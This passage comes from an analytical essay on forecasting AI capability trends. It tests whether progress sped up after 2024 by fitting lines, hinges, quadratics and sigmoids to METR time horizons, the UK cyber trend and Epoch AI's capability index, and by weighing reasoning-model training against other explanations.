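The slope formula supports METR's caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval of 28 to 94 minutes corresponds to a standard error of about 0.45 doublings. Six models with errors of that size, spread over a year, give a slope with a standard error of about 0.64 doublings a year. Going from a doubling every seven months to one every four months raises the slope from 1.7 to 3.0 doublings a year. That difference of 1.3 is about two standard errors, which would be borderline even if METR had picked the start of 2024 without looking at the scores. The calculation is rough because METR tests all models on the same tasks, so the models share some error that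 cancels out of the slope.

The later published version of METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 but still said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". By the end of 2025, about 20 months of data had accumulated since early 2024. If models were released at the same rate, the longer period alone would cut the slope's standard error to less than half its earlier value.

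METR's January 2026 estimates made the faster pace look more certain, although part of the difference came from METR changing its task suite. The table lists the estimates in days per doubling, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 212 (171–249) | not given | about 120 |
| January 2026, old suite | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
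| January 2026, new suite | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| Models to April 2026 | 188 | 129 | not given |

On the old suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 included the long-run value of 196 days, so those estimates alone did not establish a faster pace. On the new suite, the upper end of the interval is 161 days, well below 196. Forecasters most often quote the trend since 2024 as the new pace, but METR gave no interval for it.

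The published intervals also omit a source of error that matters when asking whether the pace of releases has changed. METR obtained them by resampling task families, tasks and runs, so they reflect how much the result depends on the choice of tests, but not how much the slope depends on which few models happened to come out.

The last row comes from Poleg's *Old/New*, a collection of charts that reproduces METR's fitted doubling times for 26 models. The doubling time since 2023 barely changed between January and April 2026, from 131 days to 129, even though METR had corrected its recent horizons downwards in between. If the trend had rested on a few lucky releases in 2024, it would probably have slowed as more models arrived. However, the period since 2023 includes the stall after GPT-4, so the stable figure is an average over slow and fast stretches.

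Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could still affect the slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyzes this problem. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The reanalysis allows for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed and whose length METR had to guess.

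The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. Even if failed attempts raised the earliest horizon by 28% and the latest by 47%, the difference would be only 0.2 of a doubling. At a doubling time of 89 days, horizons double about eight times in two years, so this would change the pace by 2 or 3%.

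ErnestScribbler noted that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and that the available data could not rule this out. If so, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task.

METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, still describes progress in the skills relevant to AI research as rapid. The faster pace that METR tentatively proposed from six models has therefore continued well beyond those models. The exact pace is less certain, because estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from 89 to about 120 days and depend on the tasks.

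### Two models above the UK's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tracks a similar series for cyber security: the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded both trends, but the institute considered it too early to identify a new one.

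The estimate rose from 1.5 to 2.6 doublings a year. Such a revision can happen even if the pace did not change between the two estimates. The first estimate may have been imprecise, and a few strong models at the end of a short series can sharply raise its slope.

The institute had good reason to wait after the next two models. Two high scores can be strong evidence that a series has left its old line, especially if they are far above it, but they provide very little information about the slope of the new line. If two models are released g years apart, the standard error of the slope between them is σ√2/g, where σ is the typical error in a score. If σ is half a doubling and the models came out three months apart, the standard error is 2.8 doublings a year, which is more than the estimated pace of 2.6. If they came out one month apart, it is 8.5.

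The two models' scores are therefore as consistent with a single jump as with a new rate of progress. Distinguishing a doubling time of 3 months from the known 4.7 months with 80% power would take about 15 months, assuming six models a year and errors of half a doubling. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 9-fold at the slower pace and 30-fold at the faster one, so the institute would need a steady supply of harder tasks to keep measuring it.

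### A year of data from Anthropic

When METR assessed the possible October 2025 break at Anthropic, it had a full year of data from after that date. Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models behind the acceleration, and their training ended between July and October 2026.

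Models at the end of the period influence a slope the most, and these three changed the estimate noticeably. According to Infobae, Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

A year should be long enough to detect a change this large. If the index behaved like the ECI, with seven models a year, σ = 1.6 and a known old slope of 15 points a year, it would take about seven months to distinguish a new slope of 28.5 from the old one. The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also excludes an unchanged pace. METR's overall judgement is wider, at 1.3 to 3, because it allows for more than the scatter of the scores.

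The old slope is again a weak point because, as METR warns, progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to 1.5 times. More models from 2027 would reduce the error in the new slope, but they could not show which earlier period is the right comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about it.

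## Comparing a break with other curves by how well they predict

A line with a bend is only one of the curves that can fit past scores. Progress could also speed up a little every month, or slow down and level off. Past scores seldom show which curve is right, because a flexible curve can fit them closely whether or not it describes the real trend. Forecasters therefore judge curves by their out-of-sample error, which is the error on scores not used to fit them.

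### Four curves on one series

In its September 2026 edition of the ECI, Epoch AI lists seven frontier records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024), and six more up to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). A forecaster could fit a line, a hinge, a quadratic or a hyperbola to them. The quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², gets steeper by the same amount each year. The hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), gets steeper so quickly that it reaches infinity on the date t₀.

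The table shows least-squares fits of all four curves, first to the seven records and then to all 13. The forecasts are for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5.

| Curve | Residual sum of squares, 7 records | Forecast from 7 records | Residual sum of squares, 13 records | Forecast from 13 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 97 | 149 | 146 | 159 |
| Hinge | 1.5 | 178 | 28 | 163 |
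| Quadratic | 1.7 | 214 | 73 | 169 |
| Hyperbola | 13 | infinite by May 2025 | 95 | 169 |

Fitted to the records up to the end of 2024, the hinge and the quadratic both came within about a point of every record, and the data gave no reason to prefer either. Yet their forecasts for June 2026 were 36 points apart, and both were far too high. The straight line had the smallest forecast error, 13 points, even though it fitted the earlier records badly.

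This is overfitting, in which a curve is fitted to the peculiarities of a few scores as if they were a lasting pattern. The record barely moved for a year after GPT-4, then rose 12.7 points in the six months to o1. The hinge projected that rise forward at a constant 24 points a year, while the quadratic projected a pace that kept increasing.

With six more records, the quadratic's forecast fell by 45 points, and the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity moved from May 2025 to 2029. The hinge now had a recent slope of 16 points a year, and its forecast missed the June 2026 record by less than a point.

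The newest scores strongly affect a long forecast because they change the curve's final slope, and the effect of that change grows the further ahead the curve is extended. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored one point higher, the forecast for January 2028 would be higher by 0.5 points under the line, 0.7 under the hinge and 2.3 under the quadratic. The four curves fitted to the 13 records agree to within about 3 points on the day of Gemini 3 Pro's release, but their forecasts for January 2028 are 179, 189, 218 and about 275.

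### Expanding-window cross-validation

A forecaster can't wait until 2028 to choose a curve, but can replay the past. Expanding-window cross-validation hides the later scores, makes the forecast that someone would have made at the time, and then compares it with what happened:

1. Choose a first cut-off date that leaves enough scores before it to fit every curve.
2. Fit each curve to the scores up to the cut-off and to nothing later.
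3. Forecast the scores of the models released in the next six months.
4. Square the errors, average them and take the square root. This is the root mean square error.
5. Move the cut-off forward to include one more score, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the data run out.
6. Average each curve's errors over all the cut-offs. The curve with the lowest average wins.

Ordinary cross-validation removes scores at random, so it often tests how well a curve fills a gap between two known scores. This is much easier than forecasting, and flexible curves do it well. Fitting each curve to earlier scores and testing it on later ones measures how well it forecasts.

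For example, with a cut-off at o1's release on 17 December 2024, the curves can be tested on the three records set in the next six months: Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, o3 at 147.1 and o3-pro at 147.5. The straight line fitted to the first seven records forecasts 139.1, 139.5 and 140.8, with a root mean square error of 6.7 points. The hinge's error is 5.3 points. The quadratic's is 9.6, even though it fitted the earlier records almost perfectly. The hyperbola forecasts a score above 200 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

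The hinge's lead over the line in this one window is weak evidence, because it depends on three models released within ten weeks. The replay also slightly overstates how well every curve would have predicted, because Epoch AI estimated these scores in 2026 with the help of later test results. A forecaster in 2024 would have had rougher scores.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI made this kind of comparison in April 2026 on four measures of capability. Two of the measures were the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022, and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the newer task suite.

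Epoch built the other two measures itself. The third, a mathematics index, combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the site MathArena. It fits the ECI's S-shaped curve to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The fourth fits the same curve to individual questions in version 2 of WeirdML, after correcting for marks a model could earn by guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

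Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each kind |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one break; BIC decides | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
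| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises; p sets how fast |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

None of the study's eight curves bends gradually towards a ceiling, as an S-shaped curve forecasting a plateau would. A slowdown could still appear as a flatter second part of the piecewise line or a lower slope for reasoning models.

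Because the choice of models can change a trend, Epoch prepared each measure in four ways. The first keeps only the models that set a record. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever they scored. The third turns the records into a daily series in which each record stands until the next, and the fourth draws straight lines between records. Drawing lines prevents a busy period of releases from looking like faster progress. But the hundreds of values in a daily series add no information to the handful of records used to build it.

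The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors on the next score alone and on all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month window as its main test before looking at the results, so it could not pick the window that suited a curve it preferred.

Epoch found strong evidence of faster progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning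 on such conditions. The short record before reasoning models is an equally good explanation.

Epoch also checked how easily the winner could change. It removed one score at a time (or, in a daily series, one block of 10% of the days) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With 20 scores or fewer, each removal is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve joins the set if removing just one score puts it ahead of the winner. On each of the three measures, several accelerating curves did about as well as the separate lines. Epoch concludes that progress sped up but that the data aren't enough to determine the exact rate of growth.

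There are few independent tests. The 22 months from June 2024 to the study's publication on 16 April 2026 have room for only three complete six-month windows that do not overlap. The time horizon has four, the mathematics index three and WeirdML two. Cross-validation uses many more windows, but they share most of their scores, so if a curve happened to fit the second half of 2024, that fit is counted in its favor repeatedly.

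All the windows also span the same break, so the comparison can show which curve predicted best across that break but gives little idea of which would predict best across the next. The separate lines had the benefit of hindsight too, because Epoch knew by 2026 that reasoning models needed their own line. Nobody outside the developers could have drawn that line in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model was released.

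A six-month test is also weak evidence of how well a curve forecasts over several years. The hinge and the quadratic through the 13 records differ by about 4 points six months after Gemini 3 Pro and by about 30 points after two years.

### Two S-curves and a forecast plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani examined levelling off by fitting sigmoids to METR's time horizons. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens towards a ceiling. It grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half the ceiling.

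Their simplest fit is one sigmoid through the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest growth was already over when they wrote. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, with an inflection point far in the future.

Their preferred model has two sigmoids, one for the ability of the underlying model and one for what reasoning adds:

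horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. The base curve passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing quickly for a long time, because a new technology takes over as growth from the old one slows. Growth stops after the final sigmoid levels off. On this view, the steady doubling since 2019 needed a breakthrough to continue, and it will need another to continue further.

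The evidence for the plateau is weak, as Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge when they call it a plausible alternative, and they do not offer a rigorous forecast. All their errors are in-sample, measured on the same scores they used to fit the curves. The single sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve and 204 for the two-sigmoid model. But the comparison favours the single sigmoid because they fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm.

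Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest models nearly all the influence. A 20% error is 1 minute for GPT-4 and about half an hour for the newest models in the data. The ceiling therefore depends on a few scores from 2025, just as the quadratic's acceleration depended on a few from 2024.

Later scores have refuted the single sigmoid. METR's original horizon estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. If the curve reached half its ceiling between those dates, the ceiling is roughly 3 to 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, reached 4.8 hours on the same suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised the horizons of recent models by 11 to 55%, too little to explain the difference.

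The two-sigmoid model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026. But its formula limits how much the horizon can grow. The reasoning curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the factor in brackets can't double after that. The base curve is past its own halfway point, so it can't double either. The horizon should therefore always stay below four times its value on 6 June 2026.

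Fourfold growth is two doublings, or about 10 ECI points at the rate Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. The ECI record was 162.5 in June 2026, so the model implies a lasting ceiling below 172. No model beat that record for the next 12 weeks, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. Growth had therefore continued, though the record was still below the implied ceiling. If Epoch's trend for reasoning models continued, the record would pass 172 in about February 2027. The conversion from doublings to ECI points is rough, so a score slightly above 172 would not rule out the ceiling.

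METR's own series may be inconclusive because the January 2026 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The line would go flat whether models had stopped improving or the suite had no tasks hard enough to measure further improvement.

### How much old data to keep after a break

Discarding every score from before a break is often a mistake, even when the forecaster accepts that the pace has changed. Including the old scores biases the estimated slope towards the earlier pace. The new scores alone give an unbiased slope, but when there are few of them, the estimate varies widely from sample to sample.

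*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that forecasts can improve if the analyst includes some data from before the break, which adds bias but reduces variance. The proof covers regressions whose explanatory variables are independent of the errors. The best amount of old data to include is larger if the break is small, few observations have arrived since, or the data became noisier at the break. The ECI became less noisy, which is a reason to rely less on its old scores.

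The same trade-off applies when a forecaster averages two slopes. Let w be the weight on the old slope and 1 − w the weight on the new one. If the two estimates have independent errors with standard errors s_old and s_new, and the true slopes differ by Δ, the average squared error is smallest when

w = s_new² / (s_new² + s_old² + Δ²)

The old slope gets a large weight while the new slope is uncertain, and less weight as developers release more models. The table applies this weighting to the earlier ECI example and shows the typical error in the estimate of the new pace, in points a year. In that example, the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the old slope has a standard error of 1.5, developers release seven models a year, and each score has an error of 1.6 points.

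| Months since the break | Old slope only | New slope only | Equal average | Best average | Best weight on the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 6 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 40% |
| 9 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 17% |
| 12 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8% |

Three months after the pace changes, a forecaster who knows about the change would still predict better with the old slope than with the new one. At six months, even a plain average of the two slopes predicts better than either alone. After a year, including the old slope improves the forecast very little.

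However, the best weight depends on Δ, the size of the break, which the forecaster is still trying to measure. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break to compare practical ways of handling this problem. One method estimates the break and then calculates the best mixture of data from before and after it. This usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because errors in the estimated date and size made the calculation inaccurate.

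Another method fits the same model to many windows with different starting dates and averages the forecasts, without estimating a break. It did particularly well after small breaks, which are hard to date. In one set of simulations, the break came after observation 25 of 100, but the average estimated date was observation 16. Large breaks are easier to find, and methods that dated the break first did better after them. If there was no break, using the whole series was best, and averaging over windows was only 2 or 3% less accurate.

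These simulations used at least 100 observations and forecast one step ahead, so the percentages don't carry over to 17 ECI records. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the best window depends on the direction of the break as well as its size. For a capability series, a sensible default is to average the old and new slopes for the first six to nine months after a suspected break, then rely on the new one.

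### The forecasts of November 2025, ten months later

By November 2025, 19 months after the ECI's estimated break, the best weight on the old slope was about 2%, so a forecaster who followed the formula would have used the new slope of 15.5 points a year almost unchanged. The releases since then are a true test, because no one could have adjusted the fit to suit them.

Epoch AI's data ended with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on 18 November 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives 3 September 2026 as the release date of GPT-6 Astra, 289 days later. Over that time, the new slope adds 12.2 points and the old slope of 8.3 adds 6.6:

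- at the new slope, 153.99 + 12.2 ≈ 166.2;
- at the old slope, 153.99 + 6.6 ≈ 160.6.

Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's score as 167, less than a point above the first forecast and more than 6 points above the second.

Comparing scores across editions of the index adds some error, because Epoch revises past scores. A news brief, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in spring 2026, and the September edition has 161.7. That 2.7-point shift is almost half the distance between the two forecasts. But even if GPT-6 Astra's score were too high by that much, the corrected score would still be closer to the new slope's forecast than to the old one's.

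This problem mostly doesn't affect the five records between the two models, because Epoch AI scored them all in one edition. Both forecasts here start from Gemini 3 Pro's revised score of 153.06.

| Model | Release date | Old slope | New slope | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 153.6 | 154.0 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 154.9 | 156.4 | 156.2 |
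| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 155.5 | 157.6 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 156.6 | 159.7 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 157.7 | 161.7 | 162.5 |

The root mean square error is 1.2 points for the new slope and 3.5 for the old one. All five scores are above the old slope's forecasts, and the gap grows from 1.5 points to about 5, as it should if the old slope is too low. The five results are not independent, because a Gemini 3 Pro score that was low by chance would make every forecast from both slopes too low, but it would not make the gap grow.

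The day on which a forecaster checks a frontier series can affect which slope appears to predict better. On 2 September 2026, the day before GPT-6 Astra came out, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The old slope predicted 159.6 for that day and the new one 165.3, so the record stood halfway between them. One day later, the new record was clearly closer to the new slope's prediction. The lines describe scores on the days when models set records, so a forecaster should compare them on those days, but a long wait for the next record is also evidence of slower progress.

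A single release could easily have made the worse of the two November 2025 forecasts look better, because the forecasts are less than 6 points apart and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a single model is almost 9 points wide. Epoch's line for reasoning models, based on data it collected on 1 September 2026, predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resamples of the data and adding the usual scatter of individual models around it. GPT-6 Astra's score falls well inside the interval.

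Of the four curves fitted to the 13 records, the hinge again predicted best, giving 167 for that date. The line gave 162, the quadratic 175 and the hyperbola about 177. So far, the actual scores have neither returned to the slower pace nor shown the further acceleration that the quadratic and hyperbola predicted.

They are also evidence against a single jump in late 2024 with no change of slope, which predicts about 161. They don't distinguish the hinge from a steady fast pace interrupted by the 2023 stall, because both predict between 166 and 167.

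## Whether reasoning-model training caused the 2024 break

The 2026 releases support the view that progress has been faster since 2024, but they don't identify the cause. The cause matters for longer forecasts. If a new training method gave each developer a one-time gain, progress should slow again once all of them have adopted it. If the method keeps producing gains as developers spend more on it, the faster pace can last as long as spending can grow.

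### Taking the date from outside the scores

Epidemiologists face the same two questions when hospital admissions fall after a new health law. They often use an interrupted time series, where the date of the break comes from outside knowledge, such as the day the law took effect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends the design for interventions that began at a clearly defined time. It also recommends deciding before the analysis what kind of change to expect, a step that analysts often omit.

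*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, fits two unconnected lines with the breakpoint fixed at the event. Each line needs at least two measurements, because one point does not determine a slope.

Fixing the date avoids the higher critical value that a search requires. It also makes the proposed cause testable, because if scores began to rise faster well before the event, the event did not start the rise. An analyst who searches for a date instead can usually find some plausible event near it.

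Attributing a break to an event can also credit that event with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Analysts therefore look for a comparison series that the event should not have affected. For reasoning models, the natural event date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The comparison series consists of scores from models without long reasoning, which developers continued to release into 2025. Reasoning-model training would be expected to produce a jump in scores, because developers could apply it to models they already had, and then a steeper slope as they spent more on it.

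### A break that seems to come too early

The best-fitting hinge for the ECI has its bend in April 2024, and the 90% interval for that date ends 24 days before o1-preview came out. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that reasoning models were only the most visible part of a broader shift, which included more reinforcement learning and richer training after the initial text-prediction stage. It cites METR's faster doubling in 2024 as independent support for the timing. But Kwa and colleagues fitted that trend to models from 2024 onwards without searching for a break, so the trend is evidence of the size of the speed-up but only weak evidence of its date.

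Searches for a break in METR's series give different dates. Epoch AI finds a 40% speed-up in October 2024, after the first reasoning models, while other fits place the break in the spring. Much of the difference comes from the release dates used for three early models. Epoch's table dates the GPT-3.5 score to September 2023 and the GPT-4o score to November 2024. Better models were already out by those dates, so neither score counts as a record. Ge and colleagues list both as records, dated March 2022 and May 2024, and date GPT-2 nine months earlier than Epoch does.

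A hinge fitted to the records in Epoch's table bends in October 2024, with a speed-up of 43%. With the other three dates, it bends in May 2024, with a speed-up of 67%. In each version, forcing the bend to the other version's date raises the residual sum of squares by less than 20%. METR's series therefore cannot show whether the pace changed before or after September 2024.

The date of the bend in the ECI trend is not decisive either. Moving the bend to 12 September makes the fit only moderately worse, and by the usual rule for such comparisons, September would still fall inside a 90% interval. A jump in scores in the autumn would also pull the fitted bend towards the spring.

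The scores of models without long reasoning are a more serious problem for the reasoning explanation. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, nine such models set records within this group between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and their scores rose by 10.8 points a year. The first four came out at least 12 weeks before o1-preview, and their scores were already rising at about 11 points a year. The release of reasoning models therefore did not restart the rise in the ECI frontier in the spring of 2024. Epoch's figure for models without long reasoning is 6 points a year, because its trend line starts at GPT-4 and includes the year in which the record barely moved.

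METR's series gives a different picture. The table compares measured horizons with a line fitted only to the four record-setters up to GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Long reasoning | Old line (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 13 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 14 | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 18 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 21 | 30 |
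| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 30 | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 35 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 50 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 70 | 289 |

GPT-4 was 1.6 times above this line, and the best later model in the table without long reasoning reached 1.4 times. Reasoning models then moved steadily away from the line, from 1.9 times in February 2025 to 4.1 times in November. Four models are weak evidence for the old trend, but on these tasks the lasting departure from it came after reasoning models appeared.

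### What the rival causes predict

Five explanations are in play, and they predict different things.

| Cause | Level | Slope | Kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump from the first reasoning models | A single rise from late 2024 | Returns to the old pace | Problems solved in steps |
| Reinforcement learning before o1 | Little change | Rises by mid-2024, even without long reasoning | Programming and mathematics |
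| More inference compute (computing per answer) | Rises when models start to reason at length | Stays high while answers get longer | Problems that reward longer work |
| Faster growth in training compute | No change | Rises with the compute | All |
| Recovery after GPT-4 | No change | Returns to the pace before the stall | All |

Developers switched to reasoning models at different times, so each switch can serve as a separate small experiment. The table pairs each model without long reasoning with a closely related model that has it, using Epoch's September 2026 scores.

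| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Days between | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 37 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 41 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 125 | 7.5 |
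| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 0 | 5.7 |

Ordinary progress at 10.8 points a year accounts for less than 4 points of Anthropic's gain and about 1 point or less of each of the others. After that progress is subtracted, four of the five pairs still show a gain of about 4 to 6 points. The DeepSeek and Alibaba pairs are the most informative because the two models in each pair share a base or a design and came out within a month of each other. The switches happened between September 2024 and July 2025, so no other event on a single date could have caused all the gains.

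The jump on the ECI is therefore real, but it accounts for only part of the change. Record scores among reasoning models then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 11 for other models. The jump is much smaller on METR's tasks. DeepSeek's time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, about half a doubling, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use long reasoning, beat o1-preview within six weeks of that model's release.

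Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the main reason to suspect that reinforcement learning was raising scores before o1. In June 2024 it scored only 1.2 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, but its time horizon was twice as long, a difference that normally corresponds to about 5 points. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks would produce this kind of uneven gain, but so could better programming examples in ordinary training, and outsiders can't tell the two apart from scores.

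Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computing needed to produce each answer. Epoch AI notes that developers increased inference compute, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning text within the same few months, so the dates can't separate their effects. Answer length clearly matters. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026, 15 points below GPT-5.5, released twelve days earlier, and only 6 points above GPT-4.5, which was 14 months older. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.5 Instant may also be a smaller model. Training and answer length also work together, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use longer answers well.

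**Training compute** is the weakest candidate explanation for the break. Epoch's estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4 and 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a threefold rise in 29 months. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about eight times GPT-5's, yet its horizon was 110 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but they don't suggest that compute began to grow faster in 2024. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead reports that developers scaled up pre-training, the initial text-prediction stage, a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and very little afterwards.

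GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it appeared. It led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. Rivals catching up with GPT-4 and then passing it would explain why the ECI record started rising again before September 2024. But a recovery of this kind should only return a series to its old trend line, and METR's time horizons rose to four times the level of theirs.

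The timing is wrong for a sixth explanation, that AI tools had begun to speed up AI researchers. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools were good enough to help much.

Differences in improvement between kinds of task point to reinforcement learning and longer answers as the cause, rather than compute growth or recovery, which should have raised scores on all kinds of task. Epoch found the acceleration in measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) likewise describes the largest gains of 2025 in fields where answers are easy to check. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% within the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say developers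 achieved this largely without larger training runs. This evidence is limited, though, because few benchmarks of hard-to-check work cover the periods both before and after 2024.

A two-stage account fits best. The ECI frontier began rising again in early 2024, through recovery and perhaps early reinforcement learning. Reasoning models then added a jump and kept progress fast. A hinge model allows only one change in slope, so its estimated break date is a compromise between the two stages.

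How much reasoning models contributed depends on what would have happened without them. If the other models had continued to improve at Epoch's 6 points a year, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144, and at 10.8 points a year it would have been about 151. The actual record was 162.5. Reasoning models therefore account for between 11 and 19 points, assuming developers would not have found another way to speed up progress.

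### A temporary gain or a lasting pace

The argument for a slowdown starts with how little developers first spent on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate of about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, when pre-training a leading model often cost tens of millions. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning training at 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. Developers could therefore increase reasoning training tenfold several times without adding much to the total cost.

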